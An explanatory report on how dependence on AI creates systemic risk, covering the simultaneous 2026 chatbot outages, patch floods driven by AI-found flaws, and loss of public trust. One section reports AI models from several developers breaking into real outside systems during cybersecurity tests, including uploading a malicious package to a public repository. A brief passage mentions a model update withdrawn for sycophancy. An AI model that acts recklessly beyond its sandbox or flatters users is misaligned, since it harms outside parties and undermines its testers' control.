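On the morning of 3 September 2026, Pacific time, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all failed for some users. Outages are common, but all three going down at once is unusual, according to *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026). Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone, according to *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026).

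Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the companies gave different explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. and took 34 minutes to fix. It later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic reported an infrastructure issue whose effects ended by 9:16 a.m. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

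Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis outage affected other companies, but this doesn't show that it caused the problems at OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI Downside suggests that users leaving one chatbot may have overloaded the next. That could explain some of the errors, but not the routing error that OpenAI described.

Outages could also coincide by chance, and the likelihood depends heavily on how often each service fails. If each of the three companies had an unrelated two-hour outage once a week at a random time, all three would overlap about once in 45 years. If each had one every two days, they would overlap about once a year. Outages also tend to cluster in busy hours, which makes overlaps more likely. Short outages are not rare. OpenAI alone reported ChatGPT outages on 14, 19 and 23 July 2026.

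The outage on 23 July is better evidence of dependence on a lower layer, because OpenAI (2026) traced it to an infrastructure provider. The provider's maintenance system changed more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against malicious floods of traffic switched on in more regions and blocked traffic there. ChatGPT and other OpenAI products had errors for almost seven hours in all. As in the blackout of 2003, equipment meant to protect the network made the disruption worse.

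### Why customers cannot simply switch

How easily a customer can switch to another provider depends largely on what it did before the outage. Sending a simple question to another company's model takes little work, because many software tools can connect to several models. A complex application is harder to move, because its developers may have spent months adjusting instructions to one model, and another may use tools differently or refuse different requests. A hospital that switches without testing the new model could get wrong output, which may be worse than an outage.

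The provider may also hold data that the customer needs, such as uploaded files, past conversations and customised versions of a model that the customer cannot download. During the July outage, OpenAI's file searches and downloads also had errors, so some customers may have had trouble retrieving documents when they wanted to use them elsewhere.

Rebuilding search indexes causes another delay. Many AI applications find relevant documents by comparing lists of numbers that a model computes from the text. Lists from different models are not comparable, so a customer that changes this model has to rebuild the index. At 200 documents a second, rebuilding an index of ten million documents takes about 14 hours. A customer can avoid the wait by maintaining a second index built with another model, but must pay for it all year.

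Even a customer that is well prepared to switch providers needs a rival with spare capacity. Suppose a provider with 40% of all demand fails while its rivals are using 80% of their capacity. If total demand is 100 units, the rivals are serving 60 and can serve at most 75. They can take on only 15 of the 40 displaced units, so more than 60% of the displaced demand would go unserved. To absorb all of it, the rivals would normally have to leave 40% of their capacity idle. In general, if a provider with a share s of demand fails, its rivals can replace it fully only if they normally use no more than 1 − s of their capacity.

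Automatic retries make a surge larger. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second but receives 120 new ones, and customers' software retries each refused request up to three times. The service receives about 277 requests a second in total, even though real demand exceeds capacity by only 20%. On 14 July, a configuration change at OpenAI sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, and the overload disrupted ChatGPT's website for about 40 minutes. A surge of traffic from a failed competitor could cause similar disruption on a much larger scale.

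When an AI or cloud provider fails, its rivals can protect their existing customers by refusing new ones. This stops the failure from spreading but leaves the failed provider's customers without service. A backup plan that works when one company loses service may therefore fail when thousands of companies try to use it at once. A customer such as a hospital can avoid this by reserving capacity in advance, but only if the backup provider has not promised the same machines to others.

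### Losing a provider for weeks or for good

Insolvency can cut off a service even when the technology works. When the British company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked customers for almost £1 million to keep its data centres running. They warned customers that getting their data back could take up to 16 weeks. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that AI-related firms are taking on more debt and that circular financing makes the real demand for their products hard to judge. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. If the customer then fails, the supplier can lose both its investment and its sales.

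Legal orders can also remove a provider with little warning. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. A court could also order a company to stop offering a model that infringes copyright. Such an order might affect only one country, but businesses there would lose access even if every data centre were working.

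A developer might also withdraw a model because it is unsafe. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, days after releasing it because it made the model excessively flattering. The earlier version was still available, so users lost little. They would lose much more if a flaw affected every recent version, or if they had built services that only the newest model could run. The more heavily customers depend on a model, the more harm its withdrawal causes, which gives the developer and regulators a reason to hesitate. If the model keeps running, customers avoid an outage but still face the danger.

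### Do large providers fail less often?

Spreading customers across many small providers could make outages more frequent. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own servers, which are down for 20 hours a year at unrelated times, while a large cloud provider with better engineers is down for five. Moving every hospital to that provider would cut total downtime from 2,000 hospital-hours a year to 500, so patients would be better off if each hour of downtime does the same damage.

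The result reverses if damage grows with the square of the number of hospitals that are down together, as in the earlier example of hospitals that back one another up. Expected damage is then about 20 times higher with the shared cloud than with separate servers. The cloud would have to be down for less than 15 minutes a year to do no more damage than separate servers. A shared cloud can therefore be the right choice for each hospital, and even reduce total downtime, while making a regional emergency more likely.

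Another feature in the ECB's November review, on AI and cybersecurity, partly supports each side. Around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with outside providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Most major incidents had limited impact, and none has become systemic in the euro area banking system. The ECB also notes that large providers may have privileged access to advanced AI models and the expertise to use them for defence. But much of the banks' outsourcing goes to a few major providers outside the EU, so an incident at one could affect large parts of the banking system.

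The share of incidents does not show which arrangement is more reliable unless we also know how many of the banks' systems outside providers run. Accounting for one in five incidents would be a poor record if they ran a tenth of the systems, but a good one if they ran most of them. A short history without a systemic incident is also weak evidence about the risk of rare events.

A large provider can reduce the danger by dividing its network into parts that fail separately. InfoQ reports that after the AWS outage, engineers debated whether customers should spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud. A customer with a tested copy of its system in another Amazon region could have kept many functions running that day, although some of Amazon's worldwide functions also depended on Northern Virginia. That customer would have been better protected than one that paid two AI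 companies whose services both ran in the failed region.

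## Flaws in shared software and hurried repairs

AI can lead to an outage at an organisation that uses no AI. If AI helps researchers find a serious flaw in software that millions of systems share, attackers with similar tools may soon find it too. Everyone who runs the software then hurries to install a fix, called a patch, and some patches break older systems that relied on how the software used to work. The AI worked as intended and the failure is in ordinary software, but better AI can make such failures more common by increasing the number of urgent patches.

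### The PHP and Java flaws

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Quick patching may have prevented them, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

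In November a start-up called Calif said it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on. Oracle, which owns Java, released a patch, and on 17 November US authorities urged organisations to install it (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The article also describes a Google report on attackers who use language models to work out from a patch which flaw it repairs. Publishing a patch can therefore increase the danger to anyone who has not yet installed it.

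These were two especially prominent cases among many more patches. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Patch now or test first?

Suppose a bank learns of a flaw in its payment software. If it installs the patch at once, there is a 5% chance that the patch causes an outage costing $10 million. Five days of testing would cut that chance to 1%, but the flaw would stay open in the meantime, and a successful attack would cost $100 million. The bank's expected loss depends on how likely an attack is each day:

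| | Daily chance of attack: 0.02% | Daily chance of attack: 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch at once** | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Test for five days first** | $200,000 | $1.1 million |

In general, testing is worthwhile if

h × d × A < (p − q) × B

Here h is the daily chance of an attack, d is the number of days testing takes, A is the loss from an attack and B is the loss from an outage. The chance that the patch causes an outage is p without testing and q with it. In the example, the bank should test first only if the daily chance of an attack is below 0.08%. If AI helps attackers exploit new flaws sooner, h rises, and a bank that used to test its patches may be right to stop.

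If 100 such banks all patch at once, about five have outages within a day or two, instead of one if they all test first. The number could be much higher if the patch breaks an old program that many of them use. Each bank ignores the trouble its outage causes the others, but waiting can harm them too, because attackers may use one bank's systems to reach another's. At a daily attack risk of 0.2%, the 100 banks expect to lose a total of $50 million if they all patch at once and $110 million if they all test first. Patching at once is better for the group unless having several banks down together makes each outage more than about 2.2 times as costly.

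The number of fixes matters as well as their urgency. A team that can test 200 fixes a month can keep up with 170, but if 1,400 arrive each month, its backlog grows by 1,200 a month. If each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one breakdown is 1.7% with 170 fixes and 13% with 1,400. Few organisations need every fix that Microsoft releases, but a large bank also has to patch software from many other suppliers.

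According to a CNBC report cited in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance instead considers the disruption a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs, and hopes it will ease once companies have fixed the underlying problems.

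### Six days in November 2026

Five prominent American organisations had outages between 12 and 17 November. The table gives their official explanations.

| | What stopped | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft, 12 November** | Email for most users of its business service, for almost 24 hours | Hidden defect in a July fix |
| **Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November** | All departures in the United States, for more than four hours | Faulty router during routine maintenance |
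| **JPMorgan Chase, 16 November** | Transactions delayed for customers and people paying them | Software bug |
| **Apple, 17 November** | App Store, Apple Music and other services, temporarily | Internal update |
| **National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November** | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled routine maintenance |

Microsoft's outage had the widest reach, with problems in at least 74 countries and territories, according to AFP reporting cited by Hardy (2026) in *Did AI break the internet this month?* Microsoft's final account, its *Post Incident Report* (2026), dates the outage to 12 November. 365Fanatic's summary of that report, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, says the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next. Grantham-Philips and colleagues instead date the start to 11 November, and one of Microsoft's service records gave a start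 time of 10:05 GMT on 12 November, which Redmond (2026) considers an error in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*. Some customers recovered sooner, and Redmond's own email began to arrive again after nearly 18 hours.

The defect was in a Windows fix that Microsoft had written in July for its gateway servers, the machines through which users connect to their email. Under heavy load, tasks on a server competed for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worst on new machines with many processor cores. Microsoft found nothing wrong in testing because it had used weaker machines. The fix then ran without trouble for more than three months.

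On 12 November, three ordinary conditions coincided. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, had moved to the same gateway, North American use was at its daily peak, and some servers were unavailable. Microsoft's preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated fault the day before, while the final report attributed it to planned maintenance. Losing 14% of the servers increases the traffic on each remaining server by about 16%.

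When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy servers, which then hit the same defect. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). As with the power lines in 2003, each failure increased the load on whatever was still working. Barriers that should have kept the problem within one region also failed.

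Repair of the Microsoft 365 outage was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they restarted. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that engineers had to write a new update because Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. The volume of traffic also prevented email from switching to another gateway. No messages were lost, and the harm was mostly delay.

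The technical problem started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page. The agency's ground stop, an order that keeps planes from taking off, lasted from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. About 3,500 planes were in the air when it began, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights, according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026). Grantham-Philips and colleagues call it the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years.

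### Were hurried patches to blame?

On 18 November, Stanciuc relayed a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed that week's outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. The newspaper cited three anonymous people who described private conversations with members of Congress. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check published the same day, rated the claim misleading because it conflicted with official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA.

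Both accounts can be true, because "routine maintenance" and "internal update" often include security patches. These explanations usually describe what staff were doing when a system failed, while the Washington Sun's sources described why. The evidence therefore has to be weighed separately for each outage.

The strongest evidence that a hurried patch caused an outage concerns the NSA. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching prompted by the PHP alert, and that this had happened at the NSA that day. Clayton oversees the agency and spoke on the record. The agency's own statement about scheduled maintenance is consistent with his account but doesn't mention PHP. AI had helped find the PHP flaws, so this is the best-supported example of an AI discovery leading to a patch and then an outage. However,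 the evidence is still an official's remarks rather than a published technical investigation.

The evidence is weaker for the **banks**. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking glitches to real-time patching connected with AI and cybersecurity, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the banking outages. Moynihan can speak with authority about Bank of America, which had an outage that week, but he has less reason to know what happened inside JPMorgan. Warner's office may have relied on the same private conversations as the Washington Sun's sources. JPMorgan blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems. A patch could have introduced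 that bug, but JPMorgan has not said so. Executives may also prefer to blame outages on urgent security work because that sounds better than admitting they neglected their systems.

FAA officials first said that old routers had become overloaded with data. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy the next day blamed a router fault during routine maintenance. Unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). These accounts are consistent if the update triggered the fault and the old equipment could not handle it. None of them establishes that the update was a security patch, let alone one for a flaw that AI had found. Duffy was also asking Congress for billions of dollars to replace the old equipment, so his department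 had a reason to emphasise its age.

Apple said an internal update caused its outage but did not say what the update was for, so there is no good reason to connect the outage with AI.

**Microsoft**'s outage is the best documented of these cases, but it fits the theory least well. The company said that the outage did not stem from "AI / agents", and the faulty fix predates the PHP alert by about three months. Microsoft has not explained what the fix was for, so it could have addressed a flaw that AI found. But the fix had passed load tests and worked for months, so there is little sign that it was rushed. Waiting longer to install it would probably not have helped unless Microsoft had also tested it on more powerful machines.

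The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. But the outages could still reflect common exposure if several organisations broke their own systems while repairing the same flaw. There is too little public evidence to tell whether this happened anywhere besides the NSA.

### The same mistake in thousands of programs

Steinhauer hopes the flood of patches will ease, but that depends on how many new flaws developers add while they fix the old ones. Many developers now use AI to write code, and AI can introduce the same flaw into programs that share no components.

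Suppose 10,000 developers each write a login page and 5% of them make a security mistake. If those 500 mistakes are spread evenly over 50 kinds, each kind appears in ten pages. If all the developers use the same model and it makes one kind of mistake 5% of the time, that kind appears in 500 pages. The number of insecure pages is the same in both cases, but an attacker who learns to exploit the model's mistake has 50 times as many targets.

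Older experiments suggest that models do make such mistakes, and repeat them. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, by having it complete programs in 89 situations where security flaws are common. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2024) studied how often models tell developers to install software packages that do not exist. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came up in all ten repetitions. An attacker could publish harmful software under a name that models often invent. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

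A mistake that a model repeats across many programs is also harder to repair than a flaw in a shared component. PHP's developers could write one patch for everyone, but nobody has a list of all the programs that contain the model's mistake, and each owner has to fix their own copy. However, a predictable mistake is easier to search for, and the AI tools that find flaws in old software can look for it in new software too.

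### Tests that reached real systems

AI models can also damage shared software directly. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which developers download ready-made software components.

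These were AI failures in the strict sense, because the models acted against their users' intent. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The testers' mistake also contributed, since correct isolation would have contained the models, though even without it, more cautious models would have stopped when they saw signs of a real network.

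Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Several developers had such incidents within a few months, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one company's models or test procedures.

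None of these incidents disrupted a whole sector, but the malicious package shows how a test could do so. A package in a public repository can reach anyone who downloads it, whereas a break-in at one company mainly affects that company and its customers. Suppose 50 software projects include a harmful package before anyone notices, and each of those projects is a component of 40 others. Removing the package from the repository would stop new downloads, but developers would still have to check up to 2,050 projects for copies already in use.

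## Loss of trust after a failure

Besides the direct harm it causes, a serious accident may make people distrust and stop using products that work, including those from companies that did nothing wrong. Some people stay away for years. Economists have studied this loss of trust most closely in banking, where doubt alone can ruin a sound institution.

### How doubt ruins a sound bank

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983, in which a run can happen even if none of the bank's loans are bad. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through an example in which 100 people each deposit $1. The bank invests the money in assets that double in value if it holds them to the end but return only the original dollar if it sells early. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Twenty-five depositors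 will need their money early, and the other 75 can wait.

If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells 32 of its 100 investments to pay them. The other 68 grow to $136, which is $1.81 for each of the 75 who waited. Every extra withdrawal leaves less for them:

| Early withdrawals | Investments sold | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | $1.81 |
| 50 | 64 | $1.44 |
| 60 | 76.8 | $1.16 |
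| 79 or more | All | Nothing |

If more than 56.25% of depositors withdraw, those who wait get less than the $1.28 they could have had by withdrawing immediately. Anyone who expects that many withdrawals should therefore withdraw too, even if they don't need the money and believe the investments are good. The expectation of a run is self-fulfilling, as is the expectation of calm. Diamond points out that a newspaper story can start a run even if many depositors know it is wrong, because they expect other people to act on it.

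### When checking becomes worthwhile

Diamond's depositors watch one another. Information sensitivity explains why they start to worry in the first place. People rely on something without checking it as long as checking costs more than it is likely to save. If p is the chance of an error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check that catches every error, checking is worthwhile when

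p × L > c

Suppose 200 clinics use AI to write letters to patients. Checking a letter takes three minutes and costs €2, and an uncaught error costs €500 on average, so checking saves money only if more than 0.4% of letters contain an error. If the clinics believe the rate is 0.3%, none of them checks. If a news report raises their estimate to 0.5%, all of them should check every letter, even if the true error rate has not changed. If each clinic sends 500 letters a day, it suddenly needs 25 more hours of staff time daily, and together the clinics need more than 600 extra full-time workers.

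Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström used this idea to explain the financial panic of 2007 and 2008. Investors had accepted short-term debt without examining the mortgages behind it, until falling house prices gave them a reason to check.

### Do AI users have a reason to run?

A false rumour about an AI system does not come true in the way that a false rumour about a bank can, when frightened depositors withdraw the money the bank needs to pay the others. Fear can't make a model less accurate, and a hospital that stops using one takes nothing away from the other users and may even make the service faster for them.

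Any race would be to secure replacements, such as the scarce radiologists in the earlier example. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI system, and agencies have enough radiologists to cover 30 of them. A hospital that expects few others to switch can wait for better evidence. If it expects more than 30 to switch, waiting may leave it without a radiologist, so it has a reason to book one now even if it thinks the rumour is probably false. Losing customers could also leave the provider short of money to maintain the model, though that would take months rather than hours.

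The remedies for bank runs apply less well to AI failures. In Diamond's example, the bank can stop a run by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask, since everyone else then knows that their $1.81 is safe. An AI provider that refused to let customers leave would keep them on a model that might be dangerous. Deposit insurance works because a government can raise taxes to pay depositors, but money can't undo a wrong diagnosis. A closer equivalent would be a publicly funded reserve of radiologists, which would remove the reason to rush.

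### Do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how strongly each of 45 invented news items about a nearby nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more effect than good news. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local citizens had gained the legal power to close the plant.

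The students were predicting their own reactions, and Slovic's bad events were often more specific and dramatic than his good ones. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news had more effect than good news, but people's existing attitudes shaped how they responded to the news. The asymmetry may therefore be weaker for a technology that people already like.

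*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people actually choose a statistical model's forecasts over their own. In the main task, participants and the model both used admissions data to predict how well business students would do, and participants then chose whose forecasts would decide their bonus. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had watched it make imperfect forecasts. Many who rejected the model had seen it outperform a person, and they earned less money as a result of their choice.

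Later experiments limit this finding:

- **Control.** In a follow-up by the same three researchers in 2018, about a third of participants chose an imperfect model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About three-quarters did when they could adjust the forecasts slightly.
- **First impressions.** Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, gave people identical advice on guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), people gave it a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.
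- **Repetition.** Filiz and colleagues (2021) had people predict share prices over 40 rounds with the help of an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Aversion to the algorithm fell substantially as people got regular feedback on how it compared with their own guesses.

A single visible error can drive people away from a system, but they may come back if they keep seeing its results. People can see results more easily with share prices than with rare medical errors, where feedback arrives late or never.

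### Too much trust, then too little

Cecchetti and colleagues argue that people who have come to trust an algorithm tend to trust it blindly, so they supervise it less. When someone finds an error, trust falls quickly, users become much more sensitive to information about the algorithm, and they try to leave at the same time. Because people forgive algorithms less readily than they forgive other people, they may also reject an AI system that is still the best available option, which leaves them with fewer substitutes.

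The first half of this sequence has good support. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which people followed advice they knew came from AI even when it conflicted with other information and with their own interests. Cecchetti and colleagues also divide trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, and argue that an AI system can show ability without giving any evidence of the other two.

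The claim that people are sceptical of algorithms at first is less convincing, since most of Dietvorst's participants chose the model before they had seen it err, and Logg's participants preferred algorithmic advice from the start. It is also uncertain whether lost trust would lead to a mass exit. A participant in an experiment can drop an algorithm with one click, but a hospital that has laid off its radiologists may have to keep using a system it no longer trusts.

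### From one product to a whole technology

Doubt about one product can spread to its competitors. This is reasonable when the products share a weakness, as many language models do, but doubt can also spread when they don't. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk. In their account, news organisations, public agencies, campaigners and friends pass on information about an accident, and each can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People respond by avoiding products, protesting or demanding new laws, and the effects spread from the company to its industry and sometimes to other technologies.

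An accident has a greater effect when people see it as a sign that experts do not understand or control the danger. A train crash may kill many people and change little, because people already know that trains can crash. The Three Mile Island accident caused no immediate deaths, yet it led to costly new rules and stronger opposition to nuclear power across the United States. The framework is useful for describing such cases but poor at predicting them, because it allows a risk to grow or shrink at every step.

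### What the nuclear shutdowns cost

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. By May 2012, every reactor in the country had stopped. Ten years after the accident, only nine had restarted. Fossil fuels replaced most of the lost power, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) compared deaths in cold weather across 21 large Japanese cities where electricity prices rose by different amounts. They estimated that at least 1,280 people died from 2011 to 2014 because higher prices led them to heat their homes less. Those cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if other areas responded in the same way. Officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the strain of the evacuation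 and its aftermath, and one to radiation. By these counts, the shutdown killed more people than the accident only if the estimate for the 21 cities is extrapolated to the rest of the country.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) points to a different cause, the government's requests that people save electricity. Deaths on very hot days rose more in regions with stricter electricity-saving targets. The paper estimates that the requests led to about 7,700 early deaths a year, mainly because people used less air conditioning. It also finds that the requests explain most of the fall in electricity use, which casts doubt on a study that relies on prices. The two estimates can't be added together because both cover the same years and the same drop in consumption. Both also rely on comparisons between a small number of regions that the earthquake had affected in other ways.

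Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident, although its tsunami risk is far lower than Japan's, and shut the last three in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly records to estimate how German power plants would have run without the closures. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost output, and they put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the paper estimated $12 billion a year and about 1,100 deaths, so the result is sensitive to assumptions about pollution and the value of a life.

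Critics of such estimates ask what would have happened without the accident. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so after Fukushima it returned to an earlier plan. The closures may also have strengthened support for wind and solar power. In Japan, regulators kept reactors closed partly because the accident had exposed real weaknesses, so some of the cost came from making the reactors safer. Even so, distrust after an accident at one plant helped close dozens of others, and the costs continued for more than a decade.

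### How long people remember a crash

In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) measured how long bad experiences affect individuals. They combined American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 with the stock returns each person had lived through. People who had lived through low returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of experienced returns raised the chance of owning shares by about ten percentage points.

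Recent years count most in the model, but older ones still matter. Each year gets a weight proportional to (age − k)^λ, where k is how many years ago it was. If λ is 1.5, which is close to the estimates, a 50-year-old gives last year's return almost four times as much weight as the return from 30 years ago. Because the estimates compare people of different ages in the same year, general changes in the economy can't easily explain them.

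No comparable study of AI exists, and losing one's savings in a crash is a far stronger experience than seeing a chatbot make an error. Losing a benefit or a job because of an AI system would be a closer parallel.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

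California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October because of the crash and because, it said, the company had withheld information about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that the company's staff had shown officials a video without pointing out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis. GM cited the cost and growing competition, so the accident was probably only part of the reason.

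Distrust did not spread far beyond Cruise. California let Cruise's rival Waymo keep operating and approved a large expansion of its service in March 2024. By April 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. In annual surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 55% to 68% by early 2023, before the accident, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Passengers and regulators could tell the two companies apart, and only Cruise was accused of concealment. Customers may find it harder to distinguish between AI products that run on the same model.

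### Public reaction in November 2026

The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026, whose causes probably differed, prompted some people to stock up for a disaster. Analysts quoted in *When all this end-of-the-world stuff starts to pick up* (Fore, 2026) said that 21 of the 26 expensive generators on the website of the retailer Costco had sold out on 16 November. Costco's comparable American sales were 8.7% higher in November than a year earlier. Analysts whose note is summarised in CFi.CN's *AI电网危机恐慌下 Stifel揭秘Costco销售大增* (2026) attribute part of the rise to wealthier members who feared that AI would bring down the power grid, but warn that it may not last.

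The panic was smaller than the headlines implied. Costco's sales normally grow by 6 to 7%, so fear can explain an increase of only about 2%. Fore also says the buying began in the last week of October, before any of these outages, when the British government was urging households to keep three days of supplies. The first rush has since subsided.

Rumours followed the pattern that Kasperson and colleagues described. The US government had announced in September that it would test its emergency alert system on 17 November. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that anonymous accounts promoting cryptocurrency warned that banks and the internet would shut down that day. Videos in several languages tied the warning to the outages. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) describes a doctored video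 in which President Trump seemed to announce a blackout. According to *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (Waldvogel, 2026), officials denied any link between the outages, but Senator Rick Scott wrote that people felt they were "not getting the whole story".

Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, told Watford that viral posts do not show a wider change in beliefs and that most such theories soon fade. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46% of American voters thought the failures were no coincidence, but those voters could have suspected sabotage or blamed hurried security patches, which did contribute to at least one outage. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% of respondents were worried about major cyberattacks, including 27% who were very worried.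 Few of the failures involved an AI system giving wrong output, so the episode is better evidence of how fear spreads than of whether people would abandon a failed AI product.

### What people say about AI and what they do

In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, while 63% had used it. Trust varied by task in a later survey by YouGov (2026), in which 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to give accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. Opinion has also grown more negative. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 percentage points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing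 too fast* (2026), though people can hold that view of a technology they consider reliable.

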